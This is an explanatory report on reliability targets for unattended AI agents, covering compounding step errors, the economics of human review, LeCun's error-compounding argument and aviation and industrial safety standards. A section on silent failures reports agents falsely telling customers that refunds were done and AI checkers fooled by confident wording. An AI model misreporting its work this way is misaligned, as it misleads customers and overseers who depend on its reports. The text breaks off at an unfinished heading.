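# Nines of reliability in automated AI systems, and why assistant-style models fall short of them

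## What nines of reliability are and what an assistant-style model is

Nines of reliability are a measure of how rarely a system fails. They are the leading nines in its success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Operators of telephone networks and web services have long used this measure. It has spread to artificial intelligence because companies now give language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work that nobody checks.

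An airline could use a language model to handle refunds in two ways. In the first, the model reads the customer's message, looks up the booking and drafts a decision, which a clerk reviews before any money moves. In the second, the model issues the refund itself. The second is unattended operation, which means that the results of the work take effect without a person reviewing them first. If the model gets nine cases in ten right, a careful clerk can correct the tenth in a few minutes. Without the clerk, one customer in ten gets the wrong outcome, and the airline hears only from the customers who were refunded too little.

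*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) also distinguishes assistants from autonomous systems. It argues that human review has let AI coding tools spread widely despite imperfect reliability, and that a system with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

The clerk matters because they can stop an error from becoming a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as a wrong state inside a system, and a failure as what happens when the error reaches the people or machines that the system serves. A system can include people, so if the clerk is part of the refund desk, a bad draft that the clerk catches is only an error. Without the clerk, the same draft from the same model becomes a failure.

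The clerk does have to check the output, because an error can get through even with a person in the loop. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician accepts it and does the wrong thing.

### The scale of nines

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
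| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.1 (one in 100,000) |

A success rate of p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, which need not be a whole number. A rate of 95% has 1.3 nines, and 99.95% has 3.3.

Each additional nine eliminates 90% of the remaining failures. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a desk that handles 1,000 refunds a day goes from one wrong refund every day to one every ten days. Adding nines, which AI engineers have started calling the march of nines, also tends to get more expensive as it goes on. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, says an improvement can cost up to a hundred times as much as the one before it, and recommends making a service reliable enough and then stopping.

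How reliable a system needs to be depends on how serious its failures are, which the number of nines doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management systems that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Although the systems have the same number of nines, an office would not treat them as interchangeable.

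### Being up and being right

Engineers first counted nines mainly for availability, which is whether a system is up and answering. Availability differs from reliability: Avižienis and colleagues define availability as "readiness for correct service" and reliability as "continuity of correct service". A service with 99.99% availability may be down for about 53 minutes a year.

Google measures reliability by counting requests rather than minutes of downtime, because some of its servers are always working somewhere in the world. A service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a target of 99.99%. The same method works for overnight jobs, by counting records processed successfully, and it extends easily to counting refunds decided correctly.

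A system can be highly available without being reliable. A refund system could answer every message within two seconds, all year, and still decide one case in ten wrongly. It would have excellent availability but only one nine of reliability, and an uptime guarantee from the model's supplier would cover only the availability. Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their measurements because it depends on the servers rather than on how the AI system behaves. From here on, "reliability" means doing the right thing.

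Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition transfers directly to AI systems, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of requests to expect, or where the operating conditions end. Before accepting a reliability claim, Pan and colleagues similarly require a definition of failure, a specified range of use, and evidence from the exact configuration in service. Without a definition of failure, for example, we can't say whether a system succeeded if it issued the correct refund but skipped the identity check.

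Handing a case to a person raises a similar problem. Pan and colleagues would count a system as behaving reliably when it finds its own reasoning incomplete and passes the case on. That seems right, but by this standard a system that passed every case to a person would never fail, even though it automated nothing. Reports of a success rate for unattended work therefore need to include the share of cases the system handled alone.

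### Steps, runs and silent failures

A refund system of this sort is an agent, which is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps. A step is one action or one call to the model. The refund agent might take six steps: read the message, find the booking, look up the fare rules, work out the amount, send the payment and write to the customer. A run is one attempt at the whole task. Step reliability is the probability that a single step is done correctly, and end-to-end reliability is the probability that the whole run ends correctly. End-to-end reliability is usually lower because the steps' probabilities of success multiply when errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

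Even agents with the same end-to-end success rate can behave very differently. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Its success rate is at best 60%. Another agent might reach 60% by always succeeding on the same 60% of its tasks. An airline could use the second agent by learning which cases it gets wrong and sending those to a clerk.

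Failures also differ in whether anybody notices them. A crash is hard to miss, but a silent failure produces a wrong result that looks right, so nothing raises an alarm. (In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that produces no output at all, and call the kind meant here an "unsignaled failure".) *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database query that runs without an error but groups the records by the wrong key, so the user gets a number and has little reason to doubt it.

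Agents that handle refunds also fail silently. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers and a program then checks the state of the database. The agents used models from eight families, most of them about a year old now. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action, such as refunding the customer's card, when the database showed otherwise. About 22% of runs failed in each setting, so roughly one run in ten ended with a false assurance. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200.

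The share fell to 3% of failures in the telecom part of the same test, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this check suppresses false assurances, but adds that establishing the cause would take more settings of this kind.

A second model may be a poor replacement for the clerk. Advani tested whether five models, under several sets of instructions, could tell false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The models took confident closing language as a sign that the work was done. A much simpler program that looked only at which words occurred scored 0.83. The models tested were older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

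Ordinary software testing does not catch all of this either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Its operators still found silent failures. They considered the most dangerous to be those in which the language model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user, a behaviour they call "fail-plausible".

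### How developers make an assistant-style model

An assistant-style model is a language model that developers have trained further, after its initial training, to give helpful, agreeable answers in conversation. Most developers keep parts of this process private, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of it for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process stage by stage.

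Training starts by teaching the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text from the tokens before it. For Olmo 3, that text runs to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world, but it only continues whatever text it receives. Given a customer's complaint, it may well produce a second complaint instead of a reply.

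Developers next show the model example dialogues that pair requests with good responses, and it learns to respond in that form. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

Next comes preference training, which trains the model towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method famous in 2022, when people preferred its answers to those of much larger models without such training. A later and simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of better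 and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Suspicion about assistant-style models centres on this stage because raters reward what looks good to them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later-stage training, says that preference tuning gives a model "taste", and warns that a model used as a judge can be flattered and fooled. If confident, pleasing answers score well even when they are wrong, training will produce more of them. Experiments are needed to show whether that happens often enough to reduce an agent's nines of reliability.

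The most recent addition is training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Because a program does the grading, the grades don't depend on a human rater's taste. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says taught its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes as they write out a long chain of thought before answering. *What Broke & Why* points out that the method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

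Most current agents run on models that have been through all of these stages. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes modern training as a combination of demonstrations, preference signals, checkable rewards and feedback from interaction. *PivotRL* (2026) reports that the later training of one large model, Nemotron-3-Super, covered agent tasks, reasoning and chat. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training "aimed at making it an assistant" and mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models by selecting preferred answers. It also reports the same models' results on long agent tasks.

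There are partial exceptions. *What Broke & Why* says that developers often skip preference tuning when they train for reasoning or agent work, and instead train an "instruct" model directly on checkable tasks. But an instruct model may already have had preference training, as Olmo 3 Instruct has. Ettinger and colleagues also made a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by training the base model directly on checkable tasks. Even that variant has some of the assistant's influence, because the developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of the base model's training.

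"Assistant-style" is a matter of degree. Preference training can also serve purposes other than conversation. Olmo 3 Think is the reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, and its developers used preference training partly to extend what the model could solve. Anyone who blames "assistant training" for an agent's mistakes needs to specify which stage and, ideally, compare the same model with and without it.

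### Two claims to test

This report examines two claims. The first is that unattended work needs many nines of reliability, far more than work that a person reviews. The second is that tuning a model for conversation makes those nines harder to reach. The first could be true even if the second is false, because agents might fall well short of what unattended work requires for reasons unrelated to conversational tuning, such as the difficulty of the tasks or the number of steps. The evidence comes from arithmetic, the records of people and older automated systems, tests that repeat the same task, estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete dependably, experiments on long chains of simple steps, comparisons of models before and after particular kinds of training, and reports from real use.

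## How error rates multiply across the steps of an automated workflow

Suppose a company uses an agent to process its supplier invoices. Each invoice takes 20 steps, including reading the document, finding the matching order, checking the tax, entering the amount in the accounts and scheduling the payment. The company receives 10,000 invoices a day, nobody reviews the results, and a mistake at any step makes the whole run wrong.

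If an agent processes 10,000 invoices a day and does each step correctly 99% of the time, about 9,900 invoices get through the first step without a mistake. Mistakes in the second step spoil about 1% of those, leaving 9,801. After twenty steps, about 8,179 invoices (82%) are right and 1,821 are wrong. The agent has two nines of reliability at each step but less than one nine over the whole run.

If every step has reliability p and the steps succeed or fail independently, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. If the steps differ in reliability, the run's probability of success is the product of their reliabilities.

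### Lusser's rule

Rocket engineers learned from failures that when a system needs every one of its components, its reliability is the product of theirs. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War all exploded at launch or came down too soon, although their German makers had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician who joined the project as a consultant, explained the failures with this rule, which engineers call Lusser's law. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, notes that Lusser probably built on earlier V-1 work by someone else.

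*Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952), a RAND Corporation paper, calculates how component failure rates compound in a missile. A missile with 50 components, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. The US Air Force then accepted that about 5% of piloted aircraft would abort a mission. For a 50-component missile to match that rate, each component would have to be 99.9% reliable.

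The same calculation for an agent's steps gives these end-to-end success rates:

| Step reliability | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

As long as failures are rare, the failure rate of a run is roughly the failure rate of a step times the number of steps. Making a run ten times longer therefore reduces its reliability by about one nine, and adding a nine to every step restores it. This is why the numbers barely change along the diagonals.

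For the invoice process, small differences between steps turn into large differences in the day's results:

| Step reliability | Runs that succeed | Wrong invoices per day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.8% | 6,415 |
| 99% | 81.8% | 1,821 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 198 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 20 |
| 99.995% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 99.999% | 99.98% | 2 |

If the company wants 99.9% of invoices to come out right, each of the 20 steps in an invoice needs a reliability of about 0.99995, the twentieth root of 0.999. That allows the agent one mistake in every 20,000 steps, or ten a day at 200,000 steps a day.

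### How long a run a given step reliability allows

The formula also works in reverse. If a company will accept an end-to-end success rate of s, it sets pⁿ equal to s, takes logarithms of both sides and gets n = ln(s)/ln(p). This is the greatest number of steps the run can have:

| Step reliability | Half of runs succeed | 99% succeed | 99.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step | none |
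| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 1,005 | 100 |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a benchmark counts as more or less solved when a model scores 99%, yet a model that errs on 1% of steps should fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task. By the formula, a model must make fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps to complete a million steps even half the time. The paper's system completed more than a million steps of a puzzle by correcting errors at each step.

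Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same inverse relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and draw a hopeful conclusion from it. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. To go from 64 steps to 128 with a 50% chance of success, a model has to improve its step reliability from 98.9% to 99.5%. On a single-step test, the model would look as if it had nearly stopped improving, even though it could finish tasks twice as long. The length of task a model completes can therefore grow exponentially even as its gains per step steadily shrink.

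Both readings are correct, since they come from one equation. For unattended work, though, the change from left to right across the table matters more. A model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only ten with 99% success, and only one with 99.9%. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is therefore a poor guide to how many a company can leave unreviewed. Sinha and colleagues assume that step reliability stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, but they say that real models break both assumptions.

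### When leaving work unreviewed pays

Whether the invoice process needs 99.9% depends on what a wrong invoice costs and what it costs to check one. Say a review costs c, a failure that gets through costs L on average, a share f of runs fail, and the reviewer catches a share d of the failures. Without review, the average invoice costs the company fL in losses. With review it costs c plus the losses from the failures the reviewer misses, which is c + (1 − d)fL. Leaving out the review is cheaper when

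fL < c + (1 − d)fL, which simplifies to f < c/(dL).

If a review costs $2, a wrong invoice costs $2,000 and the reviewer catches every error, dropping the review saves money only when more than 99.9% of invoices are processed correctly. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices costs $20,000 a day, the same as ten failures. Without review, the company would lose about $396,000 a day on 198 wrong invoices if each step were 99.9% reliable. At 99.99% per step it would still lose about $40,000, so the review would still be worth keeping.

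The bar moves with the stakes. If a review costs $2 and catches every failure, it sits here:

| Loss per failure | Success rate above which review stops paying |
|---|---|
| $20 | 90% |
| $200 | 99% |
| $2,000 | 99.9% |
| $20,000 | 99.99% |
| $200,000 | 99.999% |

The required reliability depends on the agent's task, so no row of this table applies to all AI agents. An agent that tags photographs and one that pays suppliers can need reliabilities three nines apart, even if they run on the same model. The requirement also depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only half, the required reliability for $2,000 losses drops from 99.9% to 99.8%, because skipping the review gives up less protection.

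The company can also review only the invoices where a mistake would be expensive. By the same inequality, a review is worth its price when the loss from a mistake exceeds c/(df). With steps at 99.99%, about 0.2% of runs fail, so a $2 review by a perfect reviewer is worth paying for on any invoice where a mistake would cost more than about $1,000.

Factories have used this rule for decades. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who shaped modern quality control, told manufacturers to inspect every incoming part if the defect rate was above the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through, and otherwise to inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of his cases. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing made sense only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were,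 but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on every television. A department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so checking made sense if more than 0.05% of transactions were wrong. Its staff got 99.9% right, which left an error rate of 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

Deming's rule applies only to a process whose defect rate is stable, and a manufacturer has to keep sampling to know that it is. The same goes for an agent, because a new version of the model or a supplier with an unfamiliar invoice layout can suddenly raise f, and a company that has stopped sampling will keep using the old figure.

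L is harder to estimate than c. It is an average, and if one failure in a thousand costs a million dollars, the company may not see one that expensive in its first few hundred failures. Some of the loss may also fall on the supplier who isn't paid, so a company that counts only its own losses will require too little reliability.

### Noticing and repairing errors

The calculation so far assumes that every mistake makes the workflow fail, but real workflows have chances to recover. For example, the accounting software rejects an invoice with no order number, and the agent then finds the number. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability e, the agent or the software around it detects the error with probability d′, and a detected error is repaired with probability r. An error remains unless it is both detected and repaired, so the effective error rate is e(1 − d′r).

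Without recovery, an agent that errs on 5% of steps completes 36% of 20-step runs. If it notices 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those, its effective error rate falls to 0.95% per step and it completes about 83% of runs, even though the model is no better at the work itself. At 10,000 invoices a day, that still leaves about 1,740 wrong. To reach 99.9% end to end, the agent would have to notice and repair 999 of every 1,000 errors.

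Silent failures limit how much detection and repair can help, because their d′ is zero. If a fifth of the agent's errors are silent, perfect detection and repair of all the others would still leave an effective error rate of 1% per step and a success rate of 82%. The false assurances that Advani counted suggest that the silent share can be large.

Adding a checker raises d′ only if the checker is good. An early-2026 article on O'Reilly Radar, a technology site, describes a pipeline in which a language model plays hands of blackjack according to strategies written in plain English. The first results showed a 57% pass rate, but the verification step was letting bad hands through, and the real rate was 31%. The engineer had asked three AI advisors to review the pipeline, and none spotted the fault.

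Later the same engineer had the opposite problem, false alarms. A second model, which scored whether the player had followed the strategy, was wrong 73% of the time because it relied on its own assumptions about blackjack. Replacing it with a lookup table raised the pass rate from 48% to 79%, mostly by no longer rejecting good hands. The recovery formula does not account for false alarms. In the invoice process, a false alarm might only waste a clerk's time, or it might lead the agent to change a correct amount.

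The lookup table also reduced the number of steps that could go wrong. Ordinary code does sums and matches strings practically without error, so moving such steps to code lowers n, the number of steps the model has to get right. If code handled 12 of the 20 invoice steps and the model did the other eight at 99%, 92% of runs would succeed, compared with 82% when the model does all 20.

Some errors can't be repaired even when someone notices them at once. An agent can correct an entry in a draft, but once it has sent money to the wrong account, getting it back depends on the bank and the recipient. This is a reason to put checks just before irreversible steps rather than spreading them evenly.

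### When one step affects the next

Lusser's rule assumes independence, and Høyland and Rausand say that it holds only "under special assumptions". The steps in an automated workflow depend on each other. The O'Reilly Radar article includes a small demonstration in which ChatGPT keeps a running score through seven word-counting steps, with the rule for some steps depending on the score so far. In one attempt, the model miscounted at the first step and did the other six correctly. The wrong score made it multiply instead of subtract at step three, and it finished on 44 when the answer was 60. In another attempt, it miscounted at most of the steps and finished on 14. The equations alone gave no reason to trust either attempt less than the other.

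That sort of dependence is why a single error is fatal, which the formula pⁿ already assumes. The result would change if one step affected the *odds* of success at another.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of this. A language model's earlier mistakes stay in its context, and each may make later mistakes more likely. If q is a step's error rate when all earlier steps were correct, and c here is the strength of this effect, the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q at 1% and c at 0.1, the error rate rises to about 6% by step 20, and a 20-step run contains 0.57 mistakes on average, compared with 0.2 without the effect. The paper presents this as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data.

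When one mistake makes later mistakes more likely, the chance of a flawless run stays the same. That chance is always exactly the product of each step's reliability *given that every earlier step went right*, whether or not the steps are independent. Mistakes can cause further mistakes only in runs that already contain one, so 82% of invoices still come out without errors. Recovery does become harder, because a run with five errors is harder to repair than a run with one. If steps become less reliable simply because the run has gone on for a long time, the chance of a flawless run does fall. Experiments have found both effects.

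Errors also aren't independent when some cases are harder than others. Suppose 5% of the invoices are barely legible scans, on which the agent gets only 80% of steps right, and that it never errs on the rest. Its average step reliability is still 99%, but 95% of runs now succeed instead of 82%, and daily failures fall from 1,821 to 494. This is because the mistakes are concentrated in the same few invoices, and a run that is already wrong can't fail again. Raising the average step reliability to the twentieth power therefore underestimates this agent's success rate.

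Clustering across runs is less welcome. If a wrong tax table spoils every invoice on one day in a thousand, long-run reliability is 99.9%, the same as with ten scattered failures a day, but the company has to deal with 10,000 wrong invoices at once. In a 2026 guest post for VentureBeat that applies p¹⁰ to business workflows, Nikhil Mungel warns that shared causes like this will account for most failures unless engineers harden the services that many steps rely on, such as logins and connections to other software.

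Duplication also helps less when errors are correlated. In Carhart's example, a missile's guidance system works 75% of the time. With a backup, both systems fail only one time in sixteen, so reliability rises to 94% if the device that switches between them works. This calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If the same vibration breaks both, reliability falls back to 75%. Similarly, a second copy of the same model, asked to check the first one's invoices, may misread the same smudged digit in the same way. The system built by Meyerson and colleagues discards answers that show signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, partly to keep correlated errors out of the votes it takes at each step.

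### When some steps do not matter

Some mistakes don't affect the outcome. If the agent files an invoice under a slightly odd name, the supplier still gets the right payment. Suppose only five of the 20 steps, such as those that set the payee and the amount, can make the outcome wrong. At 99% reliability per step, 95% of runs then succeed. The exponent should be the number of steps that can make the outcome wrong, which may be well below the number the agent takes.

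How much this helps depends on the workflow and on what counts as a failure, and most of those 20 steps presumably serve a purpose. The argument applies more widely to text, where it has become one of the main replies to a famous claim about language models.

### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, applied pⁿ to language models in 2023. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concludes that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

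LeCun allowed that training could make e smaller. In posts copied on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably err"), he said that this includes preference training on human feedback, but that training would not remove the exponential. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he made the same case in 2025. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

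Because n counts tokens, the chance of a correct answer falls very quickly as the answer gets longer. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that at an error rate of 1% per token, this chance halves about every 70 tokens, or a few sentences. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens. Language models write correct answers much longer than that, so either e is tiny or the formula doesn't describe them.

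The per-token error rate, e, could be tiny. To get a 10,000-token answer right half the time, a model would need to make a fatal error on fewer than one token in 14,000, which is mathematically possible. Under the formula, the probability of success tends to zero as length grows without limit, but practical tasks only need answers of limited length.

Most critics attacked the assumptions instead. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. When Fridman asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth, LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but there are far too many possible questions to cover, and the model will talk nonsense on the rest. That may be a fair point about unusual questions, but it is a different argument because it would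 apply to short answers as much as to long ones.

The most direct objection is that models can correct themselves. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, the writer Gwern commented that models which reason in writing before answering had already refuted LeCun. Such a model can write down a wrong estimate, notice and revise it, and end with the right answer. The chance of being wrong rises and then falls, which couldn't happen if every error were final.

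*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes the main structural weakness of writing token by token as the model's inability to roll back an early error. This is compatible with Gwern's point, because a model that can't delete a token can still write "that was wrong" and continue from there. A corrected mistake in the working does no harm when a person or program uses only the final answer.

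LeCun's defenders in the LessWrong discussion made a subtler version of his argument. They said that once a model makes a mistake people wouldn't make, it is continuing a text unlike the human writing it learned from, so it makes more mistakes and drifts further from that writing. Their example was chess, where a model that loses track of one piece goes on to propose illegal moves. One defender also showed mathematically that as an imperfect model's text gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable as a sample of human writing. The reply was that an improbable text can still be correct. A good essay, for example, needn't closely resemble what anyone else would have written.

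The drift is possible, but experiments have to settle whether it happens. The defenders thought that fixing it would require a collection of model mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has since provided a less demanding way to fix it.

Another reply is that most tokens hardly matter. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) split a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as those that carry a factual claim or a logical "not", and the rest, which are largely determined by grammar and context. The chance of a correct text is then (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key and e_non are the error rates per token in each group. They estimate from other researchers' measurements that key tokens make up 5% to 10% of the total. They also suggest that k grows more slowly than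 n, and that e_non falls towards zero as the context builds up. If k stops growing at some point, so does the damage from length. For example, a long report on one decision may contain no more key tokens than a short one.

The split is plausible, but Arbuzov and colleagues haven't shown that k grows slowly, which is the hopeful part. If 9% of tokens are key however long the text is, success still falls exponentially, only with a smaller exponent. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark and that their decay curves come from arguments rather than fits to data. They also say that when a model gets a key token wrong, the text that follows tends to be consistent with the mistake. The result is a silent failure, in which the output is fluent but wrong.

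Miranda accepts the algebra but proposes to test whether a model working with a reliable checker makes independent, unrecoverable errors. The alternative is a system that moves between two states, on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the probability that it is on track levels off at r/(e + r) instead of decaying to zero as the run gets longer. With e at 1% and r at 20%, that level is about 95%.

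LeCun's argument therefore doesn't prove that language models can't produce long correct work, but it does describe errors that nobody corrects, which are common in agents. A model can easily revise a paragraph of its reasoning, but a payment, a deleted file or an email to a customer stays as it is unless something outside the model detects the mistake. For steps like these, (1 − e)ⁿ is about right, with n counting consequential actions rather than tokens. LeCun's remark about human feedback also applies here. Training of any kind can change how often such a step goes wrong, but the remaining errors will still compound across steps.

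### What the arithmetic can't supply

The rule can mislead badly when its inputs are wrong, as Lusser's own career shows. After the war he joined Wernher von Braun's rocket programme in the United States, and Jones recounts that he announced, based on his reliability calculations, that the plan to reach the Moon would fail. Apollo 11 landed at the first attempt. NASA's analysts had calculated a very small chance of success because they used pessimistic failure rates for the components, and the agency came to put less weight on such calculations.

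Multiplying across steps magnifies errors in the estimate of p, the reliability of each step, as well as errors in the work itself. Carhart's missile with 300 components works 5% of the time if each part is 99% reliable and 74% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. An engineer who underestimates the parts' reliability by less than one percentage point can therefore predict near-certain failure for a missile that works about three times out of four. Overestimating reliability is just as easy, and it is the more expensive mistake for an agent that pays invoices.

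A company can use this arithmetic to work out what step reliability it needs, given its workflow, its losses and its chances of repair. It needs other evidence to learn what reliability a model has, how its errors cluster, or whether tuning the model for conversation made it worse. The arithmetic does indicate that even a small difference could matter. For example, if conversational tuning lowered step reliability from 99.9% to 99.8%, the invoice process would produce 392 wrong invoices a day instead of 198. A test of 500 single steps would produce, on average, one mistake from the tuned model and half a mistake from the other, a difference far too small to tell them apart.

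## Reliability records of people and of earlier automated systems

Aircraft, chemical plants and large websites have run for decades without a person checking each action, and their regulators and operators have set written limits on how often they may fail. Some limits are expressed as failures per hour, and others as failures per demand or per request. An agent that takes 100 steps an hour and errs on one step in a million has six nines per step but four nines per hour, because it fails about once in 10,000 hours.

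### Airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm it would do. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, gives these upper limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | about 10⁻⁵ |
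| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one accident per ten million hours from all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

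The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each failure mode separately. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but an aircraft with 100 catastrophic failure modes could meet the limit and still suffer a catastrophe every ten million flight hours on average. The FAA also says that its figures are not goals for accident rates.

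One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so manufacturers can't demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours by flying. They calculate it by combining the probabilities of separate failures. If a hidden fault is present one-thousandth of the time, and the part needed to compensate for it fails once in a million hours, the two will coincide about once in a billion hours, provided they are independent. The FAA also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. An AI agent that can empty a company's bank account with one wrong output would break that rule, no matter how high its success rate.

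The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Manufacturers can instead show that they specified what each part must do and verified that the design does it. This approach is hard to apply to a language model because its developers train its behaviour instead of specifying it part by part.

### Industrial safety equipment

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps one table for equipment that acts rarely and another for equipment that acts often or continuously. The bands are:

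| Level | Probability of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Sources differ on the figures for SIL 4, the top level. The table uses those from the software company itemis. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the limit for rarely used equipment at 10⁻⁶, on a page written while parts of the standard were still drafts. Rabanser and colleagues give "less than 10⁻⁵" without saying whether they mean per demand or per hour.

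A SIL 1 shutdown system may have only one nine, but that figure applies to equipment that is rarely used, which HSE defines as having to act no more than once a year. A system that acts once a year and fails one time in 50 lets through an average of one accident every 50 years, and other protective layers may stop that one too. An invoice agent acts thousands of times a day, so with the same one or two nines it would fail every few minutes.

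The second edition of the standard still applies, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The draft third edition clarifies how the scope covers artificial intelligence but mostly refers engineers to other guidance for the details.

### Error budgets

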